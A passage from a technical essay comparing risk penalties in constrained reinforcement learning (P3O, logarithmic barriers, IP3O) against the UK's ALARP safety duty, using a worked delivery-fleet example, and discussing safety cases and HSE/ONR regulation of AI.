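A designer can also reverse the order and minimise risk only after the agent has reached a performance floor, as Gábor and colleagues do for the ass that must eat enough to survive. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use a similar ordering, in which the agent puts its assigned task first but may give up some performance on it to avoid harmful side effects. In one of Miura and colleagues' test problems, a racing car's first objective is time and its last is avoiding unsafe places. This order removes the incentive to use up a risk budget, because the agent gives up any reward above the floor that it can trade for lower risk. With a floor of £860k a year, the fleet runs C, as the duty requires. With a floor of £940k, it runs B and does not move to C, although the move would cost only £4m per death avoided. With a floor of £330k, it runs D half the time and stops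 for the other half, paying £66m per death avoided for the last reduction. The floor works only if the designer already knows what C earns, and a company has no legal right to a minimum profit. A floor can also require more risk than the tolerability limit allows, so the designer would have to keep that limit as a separate constraint.

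## Penalties that keep pressing below the limit

A penalty on risk can lead to any result between those of lexicographic priority, which requires every possible reduction in risk, and a CMDP, which requires no reduction below its limit. Where the result falls depends on the penalty's pressure, which is how much the penalty grows with one more unit of expected cost.

Suppose an agent maximises J_r(π) − φ(J_c(π)), where φ is the penalty. It gains from taking more risk until φ is as steep as the trade-off curve. Between D and C, the fleet earns £10m for each extra expected death, and between C and B it earns £4m. The agent therefore stops at C if the slope of φ there is between £4m and £10m per expected death, provided that the slope never falls as risk rises.

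### Penalties that start at the limit

Many penalties in safe reinforcement learning are zero below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues describe one, P3O, that deducts η × max(0, J_c − d). Once the weight η is large enough, P3O has the same best policies as the CMDP. In the fleet, any weight above £1.2m per expected death gives the 40:60 mix of A and B. Raising the weight to £1bn makes no difference, because the company pays nothing while it stays within 0.07 expected deaths.

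Other penalties grow with the square of the excess. The marginal penalty is then zero at the limit, so the best policy goes slightly over the limit. With a penalty of ½ρ(J_c − d)² above the limit, the fleet would exceed its limit by £1.2m/ρ, and ρ would have to be £1.2bn to keep the excess to 0.001 expected deaths.

Augmented Lagrangian methods do penalise risk slightly below the limit. The penalty per extra expected death is λ + ρ(J_c − d), once this is positive. Suppose λ has settled at £1.2m and ρ is £60m. This rate then starts rising from zero at 0.05 expected deaths and reaches £1.2m at the limit of 0.07. Between those points, the company earns £1.2m per extra expected death and is penalised by less than that, so it still goes to the limit. The early penalty steadies training without changing the final level of risk.

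Some researchers see the lack of pressure below the limit as an advantage. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues penalise only runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. In their example, the limit is 4, two routes give a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a third gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 3. A Lagrangian penalty needs a weight above 2.5 before the third route scores best, because it also applies to that route. Their penalty needs a weight above only 1. A smaller weight can therefore keep the agent within the limit, but they also prove that, at equal weights, the expected cost from runs within the limit is at least as high as under the Lagrangian penalty.

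Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a factor that falls as the expected total cost rises. In their example, the limit is 25 and the factor is 0.996 at a cost of 20, 0.67 at 24 and zero at 25. Going from 20 to 21 removes less than 1% of the original reward, while going from 24 to 25 removes two thirds. They chose this shape to leave the reward almost unchanged until the agent is very close to the limit.

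### Constant and rising prices

A constant price on risk adds the same penalty for each extra unit of risk, whatever the current level. If the price is set at the ALARP figure of £6m, the result is the priced objective, under which C scores best.

HSE believes that the disproportion factor may grow with risk. A designer can imitate this with a price that rises from a factor of 1 at zero risk to a factor of 10 at the limit:

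marginal price = £2m × (1 + 9r / 0.07)

where r is the number of expected deaths per year. At C, the next expected death is priced at about £9.7m. This is just below the £10m that the fleet earns per death between D and C, and far above the £4m it would earn by going on to B, so the agent runs C.

The result is close. If V were £2.4m, the price at C would be about £11.7m, and the agent would run C on 73% of days and D on the rest. The bottom of the scale is also disputable, because HSE says "the disproportion must always be gross", which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 1. If the factor started at 2 instead and rose to 10, with V at £2m, the agent would run C on about 81% of days and D on 19%.

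The penalty is the sum of these prices over every unit of risk from zero upwards, £2m × (r + 4.5r² / 0.07), or £176k a year at C. An engineer might mistakenly multiply the fleet's whole risk by the price at its current level. Extra risk at C would then add to the penalty at a rate of £17.4m per death, and the agent would run D on 72% of days. To avoid this during training, the program can recalculate the marginal price from its latest estimate of expected deaths and use it as the charge for the next batch.

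A rising price should also be based on a sensible measure of risk. If the company doubles in size and endangers twice as many people, mode C causes 0.06 expected deaths, and the formula gives a price of £17.4m even though no individual is in more danger. A designer could avoid this by basing the factor on individual risk.

### Logarithmic barriers

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought a much older tool from optimisation, the logarithmic barrier, into constrained reinforcement learning. Their agent maximises

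J_r(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_c(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the unused budget d − J_c shrinks to zero, so the agent should never touch the limit. The pressure is 1 / (t(d − J_c)), which doubles each time the unused budget halves. On a straight stretch of the trade-off curve with slope λ*, the pressure equals the slope when

unused budget = 1 / (tλ*)

The quantity 1/t is an amount of reward. If it is £12k, the fleet stops at 0.06 expected deaths, 0.01 below the limit, and earns £12k less than the best mix. Liu and colleagues prove that, with one constraint, the lost reward is at most 1/t.

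They treat this sacrifice as an approximation error. Increasing t reduces the error, and in their experiments it also raised both reward and cost. As t grows, the unused budget disappears and the agent behaves as it would in a CMDP.

A designer could keep t small on purpose. With 1/t at £240k, the pressure at C is £6m and the fleet stops there. But the pressure depends on the distance to the limit, not on the value of preventing a death. If the regulator loosened the limit to 0.10, the pressure at C would fall to £3.4m and the agent would move to an even mix of B and C, so the company would take more risk even though it was already well below the old limit.

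The barrier did make a difference in a test with a loose limit. A simulated robot earned reward for collecting apples and had to limit the number of bombs it picked up. Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 0.1 bombs per run to 1. CPO started at about 0.8 bombs and rose to 1, while IPO fell to about 0.25. Each earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Even weak pressure can prevent much of the harm when causing more of it adds so little reward.

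Barriers are less reliable near the limit, where the logarithm changes very quickly. The logarithm is also undefined at or above the limit, so the agent has to start from a safe policy. IPO's average cost ended above the limit of 25 in eight of the nine tasks that Belouadah and colleagues ran.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line. The pressure is 1 / (τ(d − J_c)) until it reaches τ, then stays at τ even above the limit, so training can start from an unsafe policy. Raising τ increases the maximum pressure but weakens the pressure far below the limit. Suppose the fleet measures benefits in millions of pounds. At τ = 6, the pressure at C is about £4.2m and the fleet runs C. At τ = 20, the maximum pressure is more than three times as strong, but the pressure at C is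 only £1.25m and the fleet moves to B.

A logarithm can also be a permanent part of the objective instead of an approximation to a limit. *AETDICE* (2026) adds the term log(x − R_th) to the task goal of a simulated walking robot, where x is the robot's safety return and R_th is 80% of the highest possible return. The robot stayed up with this term, but without it pursued efficiency until it collapsed. The term still rewards safety above the threshold, but each further gain adds less. A small increase in safety return is worth 19 times as much at 81% of the maximum as at 99%.

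### IP3O

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reward agents for staying below the limit. Their method, IP3O, uses a function called CELU, which is also used inside neural networks:

CELU(x) = x if x ≥ 0

CELU(x) = α (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Here x is J_c − d, and IP3O subtracts η × CELU(x) from the reward. Above the limit, this is an ordinary penalty with weight η. Below the limit, CELU is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus. The pressure there is

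η × exp(−(d − J_c) / α)

It equals η at the limit and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each α of unused budget. The bonus never exceeds ηα, however safe the agent becomes.

Hazra and colleagues fade the bonus instead of keeping a constant slope below the limit because they worry about excessive caution. In their example, a robot must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, where a small disturbance could make it fall in. Some bonus for safety moves the robot away from the edge, but a bonus that keeps growing could outweigh the goal, so that the robot never reaches the rock.

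A constant slope puts the same price on every unit of risk, and whether it makes an agent too cautious depends on how high that price is. At the ALARP price, the agent is only as cautious as the duty requires. If η is a training setting with no monetary meaning, nobody can tell whether the resulting caution is excessive, so fading the bonus is a reasonable safeguard.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O with a limit of 25 and η = 20, and changed α between groups of tasks. On tasks where robots had to run without going too fast, with α = 0.5, IP3O stayed within the limit and earned more reward than most other methods. FOCOPS and PCPO earned more on two of these tasks but struggled to meet the limit. On tasks with balls and cars in the Bullet Safety Gymnasium, with α = 1, IP3O complied best with the limit overall but gave up a little reward. On navigation tasks, with α = 0.1, it earned much more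 reward on some tasks but often exceeded the limit.

They also varied α directly on two running robots. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 did little more to improve compliance.

These tests provide little evidence about risk far below the limit. At α = 0.5, the formula's pressure is about 22,000 times weaker at a cost of 20 than at 25. The bonus works as a narrow safety margin, which makes violations less frequent but gives the agent almost no reason to reduce its cost from 20 to 10.

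### Where IP3O settles

On a straight stretch of the trade-off curve, the agent stops when the pressure has fallen to the slope λ*. Solving η × exp(−u/α) = λ* for the unused budget u gives

u = α ln(η / λ*)

whenever η is larger than λ*. In the benchmarks, if λ* were 1, the unused budget would be 0.3 at α = 0.1, 1.5 at α = 0.5 and 3.0 at α = 1, out of a limit of 25. A margin of 0.3 is too small to absorb much fluctuation in training, which fits the frequent violations at α = 0.1.

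The formula conflicts with a theorem in the paper. Hazra and colleagues state that if η is at least λ*, the policy their method converges to also solves the original constrained problem. But when the limit restricts reward, every solution to that problem uses the whole budget, while IP3O's optimum leaves α ln(η/λ*) of it unused. The formula and the theorem agree only if η equals λ*.

The proof fails at the case below the limit. It requires

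η × CELU(x) ≥ λ* × x for every x < 0

and justifies this by noting that CELU never falls below −α. That is true but not sufficient. Just below the limit, CELU(x) is almost equal to x, so the condition becomes ηx ≥ λ*x, which is false for negative x when η is larger than λ*. Take the fleet with η = £6m, λ* = £1.2m and α = 0.01. At 0.06 expected deaths, x is −0.01, the left side is about −£38k and the right side is −£12k. The same argument works for P3O, whose penalty below the limit is zero and therefore greater than λ*x.

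The other half of the proof also has a gap, because it shows that IP3O's best policy meets the limit but not that this policy earns as much reward as the best constrained policy. The paper comes close to acknowledging this in an appendix, which states that the policy "keeps updating" below the limit and that this restricts the reward it can earn.

The theorem is wrong, so IP3O agents can leave some of the risk budget unused. This helps a designer who wants agents to go below the limit, but the effect on the fleet is small. With α = 0.01 and η = £6m, the unused budget is 0.01 × ln 5, or about 0.016. The fleet settles at 0.054 expected deaths, far above C's 0.03, although η equals the ALARP price. It runs B on 92% of days and A on 8%. Stopping every van would earn a total bonus of less than £60k a year.

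To reach C with the same α, the designer would have to raise η to about £218m. They could instead keep η at £6m and raise α to about 0.1, which would make the pressure fade so slowly that the penalty would resemble a constant price.

### Which shape fits the duty

The table compares the pressure of six penalties, in pounds per expected death.

| Penalty | At D (0.01) | At C (0.03) | At B (0.05) | Just below 0.07 | Where the fleet settles |
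| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3O, η = £6m | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | 0.07 |
| Constant price | £6m | £6m | £6m | £6m | 0.03 (C) |
| Rising price | £4.6m | £9.7m | £14.9m | £20m | 0.03 (C) |
| Barrier, 1/t = £12k | £0.2m | £0.3m | £0.6m | No upper bound | 0.06 |
| Barrier, 1/t = £240k | £4m | £6m | £12m | No upper bound | 0.03 (C) |
| IP3O, α = 0.01, η = £6m | £0.01m | £0.1m | £0.8m | £6m | 0.054 |

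The last four are diminishing-returns penalties, whose pressure weakens as risk falls. This agrees with HSE's view of the disproportion factor, but the lowest factor in the official guidance is 1, so the pressure should never fall below the £2m value of preventing a fatality. IP3O's pressure falls below £2m once the fleet causes fewer than about 0.059 expected deaths. At C it is about £110k per death avoided, roughly a twentieth of V.

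A constant price of κV is the simplest penalty that fits the duty, and the natural choice when the company has settled on one disproportion factor. A rising price fits better if the factor grows with risk, provided the price starts at V or higher. The barrier with 1/t at £240k gives the right answer for this fleet, but only because someone chose t to match C, and nothing in the method ties its pressure to V when the limit changes.

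### Giving less value to further reward

A designer can also leave the penalty unchanged and make each further gain in reward count for less. Economists call such a value function concave. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) links diminishing value to over-optimisation, in which an agent pursues some goals until the overall result gets worse. A delivery company that rewards its agent as much for the ten-thousandth parcel as for the first may cause this if customers value the later parcels less.

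Giving the expected benefit J_r a concave value does not stop a CMDP agent from going to the limit, because for any increasing function U, the policy with the highest J_r also has the highest U(J_r). *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about agents with a single goal, which keep maximising even when further gains are worth less. It suggests a value that starts to fall once the agent has earned enough. If the agent has several goals, a value that flattens for one can shift its effort to the others.

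Concavity therefore helps only if risk also has a price. Suppose each pound of yearly benefit above £860k counts as a third of a pound, and the penalty for each expected death is £2m. Above £860k, the company then needs £6m of real benefit to justify an expected death, so it stops at C. The designer has to know what C earns to set the threshold at £860k. A constant price of £6m per expected death would give the same result without that knowledge.

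Valuing benefit by its logarithm avoids choosing such a point, but it conflicts with the law. Changes in the logarithm depend only on percentage changes in benefit, so two companies that lose the same percentage at each step make the same choices. Suppose a smaller rival has the same risks as the fleet but earns a tenth as much in every mode. Moving from C to D loses the rival only £1m per expected death avoided, so the duty requires that step at an ALARP price of £6m. But if the weight on risk leads the fleet to choose C, the rival also chooses C. The logarithm in effect excuses the rival because each pound matters more to a smaller company, whereas HSE refuses to consider a company's size or finances.

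Designers must also decide whether to apply the function to the average benefit or to each run's total before averaging. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that no ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current step, can express the standard concave functions of total reward. With these functions, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already earned. A fleet that had met its annual target by November might drive more carefully in December, while one that was behind would still take risks to catch up.

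### Setting the weight

Penalty weights are hard to choose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one whose result was closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy. A Lagrangian method reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes and achieved 84% accuracy. In another task, finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs.

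They were looking for weights that would hit a given level. ALARP instead gives a price, which the designer can calculate from V and κ without trial runs. An imprecise price may still be good enough, since anything between £4m and £10m selects C. The difficulty returns if the reward is in points instead of money.

Ramirez and colleagues also show that a constant weight can miss some solutions. If C earned only £780k, and so fell below the trade-off curve, no constant price per expected death would select it. The agent would run B at prices below £7m and D at prices above £7m. A designer who needed exactly 0.03 expected deaths and could not alternate between modes would have no constant price that achieved it. The duty doesn't require that figure, so missing C does not matter if the company can alternate between B and D.

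Excessive caution is a more practical worry. An agent that has not yet learned to earn much reward may find that doing nothing scores best and stop exploring. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues cut their penalty weight by 5% when recent runs have all stayed within the limit. Eight such cuts would bring an ALARP price of £6m below £4m, and the fleet would switch from C to B. A lower price early in training is harmless in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, if the price is back at κV by the end.

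Caution can also be dangerous if people fall back on something more dangerous. An overcautious delivery agent, for example, may leave customers driving to the shops. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of them HSE staff, argue that anyone judging a new model should count the risk of existing practice as well as the harm from the model's mistakes.

### Why a price still needs a limit

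Without a limit, a constant price on risk allows any amount of risk that earns enough. Suppose another company has the same five modes and risks as the fleet but earns six times as much in each. Moving from A to B would cost it £7.2m per expected death avoided, more than the ALARP price of £6m, so it runs A and causes 0.10 expected deaths a year, above the tolerability limit of 0.07.

The rising price works better here. It reaches £14.9m at B, more than the £7.2m the company would earn by moving towards A, so the company stops at 0.05. But a company that earned 17 times as much as the fleet would gain £20.4m per expected death between B and A. The price at the limit is £20m, so this company would slightly exceed the limit. The tolerability limit is meant to hold in normal circumstances whatever the profit, and no finite price can guarantee that.

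Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly for accountability. A constraint sets a level that others can check, and relaxing it means changing a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but pass for routine tuning. British safety policy includes both kinds of demand, so the penalized objective keeps the tolerability limit as a separate constraint.

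In the Lagrangian program for that objective, the charge never falls below κV. With a rising price, the minimum is instead the marginal price at the estimated level of risk. For the company that earns six times as much as the fleet, a constant price of £6m is too low to enforce the limit, so the program raises the charge to about £7.2m. The best policy is then the 40:60 mix of A and B, which uses the whole risk budget and still meets the duty, because any further reduction in risk would give up at least £7.2m per death avoided. Ramirez and colleagues add that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint, a warning the company would not get from a price alone.

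## What a duty-holder must show beyond the policy

An agent trained with a price of £6m on each expected death and the tolerability limit as a constraint chooses mode C, but this does not by itself make the fleet's risk ALARP. Solving a CMDP compares only policies that use a fixed list of actions in a fixed environment. The duty covers every reasonably practicable measure, including changes to the actions or the environment. The company could fit better sensors, redesign its depots, hire someone to supervise the agent, train the agent by another method or stop using an agent.

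### A sensor outside the action set

Suppose a new sensor would cut expected deaths in mode C from 0.03 to 0.02 a year and make no difference in the other modes. It would cost £30k a year, including fitting and maintenance. That is £3m per expected death avoided, half the ALARP price, so the company must fit it. The agent cannot learn this in training, because none of the five modes includes the sensor. If it runs C without the sensor, it has solved its learning problem perfectly, but the company is still breaching its duty.

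The designers could add C with the sensor as a sixth mode. It brings in £830k with 0.02 expected deaths, which scores £710k at the ALARP price, compared with £680k for C alone, so the agent would choose it. Designers can therefore use an objective with the right price to assess any measure they add to the model with a fair estimate of its effects, but somebody has to think of the measure first. ONR expects operators to ask what more they could do, and they can't answer that by looking only at the actions the agent already has.

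A new measure can also change the comparison between modes. If the sensor cut expected deaths by a third in every mode, moving from B to C would avoid about 0.013 expected deaths instead of 0.02. The cost of the move would rise from £4m to £6m per death avoided, which is exactly the ALARP price. So the company has to compare the modes again each time it adopts a measure.

A company can change the training program. In benchmarks by Belouadah and colleagues, one method earned about as much reward as another on the Hopper task, with less than a third of the safety cost. If switching programs takes an engineer a week and prevents that much harm, the switch is probably reasonably practicable.

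### Good practice and the choice of design

HSE makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with relevant good practice, not by calculation. A company that adopts good practice for a risk usually needs no analysis of its own, although the duty still applies. According to ONR, the law does not require best practice, meaning the very highest standard of control, and an operator may depart from good practice if its own approach reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

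Little good practice exists for learned agents. ONR finds good practice less helpful in novel circumstances, where it expects existing practice to be only the starting point for a more detailed demonstration. HSE also warns that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good, so the delivery company could not defend itself by showing that every other fleet also trains its agents to use the whole risk budget.

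How a company reduces risk matters, as well as how much. In its design guidance, HSE prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, and controlling it to giving people protective equipment. A count of expected deaths does not distinguish between these. Moving a collection point away from a school entrance removes the hazard there, whereas an agent that has learned to slow down outside the school only controls it. ONR also prefers robust engineered protection to procedures that people must follow. A speed limiter on the van is easier to inspect than a neural network's learned caution, which is a reason to fit one even if the estimated number of deaths is the same.

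Timing affects what is practicable. HSE considers the design stage the best opportunity to reduce risk, and accepts that a measure may be reasonable in new plant but not in existing plant, because retrofitting is often more expensive. If retrofitting the sensor to the present vans cost £70k a year, the company could refuse because that would be £7m per death avoided. But if building the sensor into new vans cost only £30k a year, the company would have to specify it the next time it bought vans.

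HSE's exception for essential designs is unlikely to let the company exclude options such as human dispatchers by arguing that a learned agent is central to its business. The essence of this business is delivering parcels, which dispatchers can also organise. The company must therefore consider dispatchers, although it may reject them if they would be less safe or far too expensive.

The company has to subtract any risk a safety measure adds to the hazard it is meant to reduce from the measure's benefit, and assess any different hazard it creates separately. HSE's example is a scaffold with fans, which are platforms that protect the public from falling objects. Scaffolders can fall while putting up the fans, so the employer must also make that work as safe as is reasonably practicable. Likewise, if technicians have to climb onto the vans to clean the new sensors, the company must control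 the risk of falls. It should not fit the sensors if, even with those controls, falls would be a greater danger than the crashes the sensors prevent.

HSE also wants duty-holders to assess the whole system instead of one hazard, place or period at a time. A simulator that covers only driving leaves out loading, charging and repairs, so even a perfect policy for the simulated problem is no evidence about those risks. HSE adds that a measure too expensive for the whole system may still be practicable in particular places. Suppose a camera system would cost £100k a year across the fleet and avoid 0.01 expected deaths. That is £10m per death avoided, so the company could refuse it. If a fifth of the vans work near schools and account for 0.006 of those deaths, fitting the system to them alone would cost £20k a year, or about £3.3m per death avoided, and the company would have to fit it there.

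### Who owes the duty

The duty belongs to the company. An agent has no money, time or trouble to sacrifice, and nobody can prosecute it. The company chooses the agent's available actions, the reward, the cost limit and the training method, so it cannot defend itself by proving that the agent followed the best policy for the problem the company set.

The British regulator, HSE, applies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to AI as it does to any other technology. It requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including protection against cyber attacks. At a January meeting, HSE's board (2026) noted that duty-holders must identify and manage the risks from their use of AI. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

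In the safety engineering that Feakins and colleagues describe, a "risk owner" or duty-holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. A training program can inform that decision, but an executive has not made the decision if they simply accept the point where the program stops.

Suppliers also have duties under section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers the design and supply of articles for use at work. The operator must still control the risks of its own work, which is harder when it does not control the software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers of large language models can change them without notice, so an operator may be running a different model from the one it assessed. The delivery company could avoid this by keeping a fixed version of its agent or by requiring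 notice before every update.

### Comparing a model with human inspectors

Di Francesco and colleagues compared a learned model for inspecting welds with alternatives to using it. The model uses X-ray images (radiographs) to classify each weld as sound or as having one of three defects: cracking, porosity (trapped gas) or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach deep enough into the joint). Some welds hold together pressure vessels and pipelines, so a missed defect can be dangerous.

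They considered three inspection methods. In manual inspection, a person examines every radiograph at £350 each. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever the model flags. In the hybrid method, a person checks only the radiographs where the model flags cracking or lack of penetration, the two more serious defects.

On 246 test radiographs, the model was right 231 times. It passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound, but found all 60 cases of lack of penetration. Because 60 successes do not prove that the model never misses this defect, the analysis adds one imaginary result of every kind to the real results for each type of weld. The estimated chance of passing a weld with lack of penetration as sound is then 1 in 64. On the study's figures, a failure from this defect would cost about £97,500 on average, so a mistake that never occurred in testing adds about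 £1,500 to the expected loss for each such weld.

The table gives the expected loss per radiograph, including inspection, repairs and failures.

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid method has the lowest loss for sound welds, and manual inspection has the lowest loss for every kind of defect, so the choice depends on how common defects are. If all the defects are cracks, the hybrid method has the lowest expected loss when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the threshold is about 84.5%.

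Choosing the lowest expected loss is different from applying the gross disproportion test. Di Francesco and colleagues regard the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefit, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1 rather than the 3 used for the fleet.

The difference can change the decision. Suppose 90% of welds are sound and the rest are cracked. The expected loss per weld is about £384 for the hybrid method and £450 for manual inspection, so a company minimising expected loss would choose the hybrid method. The £384 includes about £215 for failures that manual inspection would prevent. Manual inspection costs about £282 more in inspection and repairs, which is only 1.3 times that £215. If all of the £215 represents harm to people, manual inspection is compulsory at a factor of 3. The company could use the hybrid method only if more than about 95% of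 its welds were sound.

Some of the loss from a failure would be damage to the company's own property, which the factor does not multiply. Even if only a sixth of the loss were harm to people, manual inspection would still be required in this example.

The study assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic, but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the model. Less reliable inspectors would hardly change the comparison for cracks, because the hybrid method sends most cracked welds to the same inspectors. The comparison would change more if inspectors tended to miss the same cracks as the model.

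### Safety cases for learned agents

Operators of dangerous systems often present their reasoning in a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by rigorous evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They warn against "paper safety", in which the safety case serves only to approve decisions the developers have already made.

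*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) considers safety cases for reinforcement learning hard to construct and proposes a framework, demonstrated on three uses of small drones. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller worked example, in which a simulated delivery vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out. Each stage of the paper's method, from the safety requirements to deployment, produces part of the safety argument.

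The task description says the vehicle should minimise its time in unsafe zones. A hazard study finds that about 20 time steps in these zones could seriously endanger the goods, and the requirement becomes a limit of 20. The developers train an agent with penalties for entering the zones and for hitting an obstacle, and a separate team verifies it.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
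| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The tests that start near the obstacle are the most valuable evidence here because they revealed failures that the random tests' averages had hidden. The other results are weaker than they look. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the reported 15.9 steps is an average, so many missions could still exceed 20.

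A vehicle that met all three requirements would pass, even if a cheap change could halve its collisions. If the vehicle fails in deployment tests, Imrie and colleagues suggest a shield as a possible response. A shield is a program that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe. Under ALARP, the developers would have to consider the shield even if the vehicle passed. They might do this when setting the requirements, which the method leaves to the wider safety process.

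Some engineers would object to treating further risk reduction as part of safety. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) report a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define the safety of autonomous systems as satisfying a set of constraints rather than optimising risk. McGeorge and Glomsrud agree that constraints are the way to manage risk, and extend this view to all complex systems. The view is compatible with ALARP if one constraint requires the operator to have taken every reasonably practicable measure. A limit on the policy's expected cost cannot express that constraint, because whether it is met depends on what else the operator could have done.

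Nuclear regulators have begun to apply ALARP to AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report prepared with HSE and the Environment Agency, examines two proposed uses of image-recognition software at nuclear sites. ONR expects the safety case for such a system to show that its risks are ALARP. It accepts the temporary increase in uncertainty that new technology may bring only if the risk remains tolerable and ALARP, and it suggests extra protective measures during early operation. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and neither use involves reinforcement learning.

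*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, recommends analysing the whole system before its AI component. An operator may be able to accept more uncertainty about the component if another safeguard would catch its mistakes.

### The fleet's safety case

The delivery company's evidence would begin with the trade-off curve. The company could train agents at several prices per expected death and report each agent's benefit and risk. At £2m, £6m and £20m, the agents should choose B, C and D respectively. An inspector could then see what the next reduction in risk would cost, which they could not learn from the results of a single trained agent.

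The safety case should also record the options the company rejected. No general rule requires this, but HSE finds it difficult to see how anyone could show that a risk is ALARP without mentioning the discarded options. In *SMP07* (2007), a procedure now out of date, the Ministry of Defence similarly expected projects to show that they had actively and systematically looked for further ways to reduce risk. The company's record might include the following options, each compared with running mode C with the sensor.

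| Option | Sacrifice per year | Expected deaths avoided per year | Sacrifice per expected death avoided | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate depot exit for vans | £8k | 0.002 | £4m | Adopt |
| Retraining on rare road situations | £5k | 0.001 | £5m | Adopt |
| Mode D | £170k | 0.010 | £17m | Refuse |
| Remote human supervisor | £120k | 0.005 | £24m | Refuse |
| Human dispatchers instead of the agent | £90k | 0.001 | £90m | Refuse |

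*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk left after precautions must be both limited and justified. In this safety case, the tolerability limit caps that risk, and the reasons for refusing the last three options justify it.

The company also needs to test each decision against errors in its estimates. The sensor still passes if it prevents only half as many deaths as the company expects, but the refusal of mode D is less secure. If every mode causes three times as many deaths as the company estimates, D costs about £5.7m per death avoided and becomes compulsory. To justify refusing D, the company would have to show that its estimates were already cautious. For complex sites, HSE advises using several methods of risk assessment rather than one, which would help to reveal an underestimate.

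The safety case must also specify when the company will reassess the risk. The defence procedure called for a new assessment after changes to the system, its assumptions or its surroundings, and as equipment aged. For a learned agent, Di Francesco and colleagues add retraining and drift, a gradual change in the data the model receives. The company could set numerical triggers, such as a rise in near misses above the predicted range. An agent that kept learning on the road would change its own policy between assessments. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every such change is safe, so the company would do better to freeze the agent and assess each new version before using it.

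A duty-holder also needs to set triggers for reconsidering the options it rejected. The company turned down the remote supervisor at £120k a year, or £24m per death avoided. If better software let one person watch four fleets just as effectively, the company's share of the cost would fall to £30k a year, or £6m per death avoided, and it would have to provide remote supervision.
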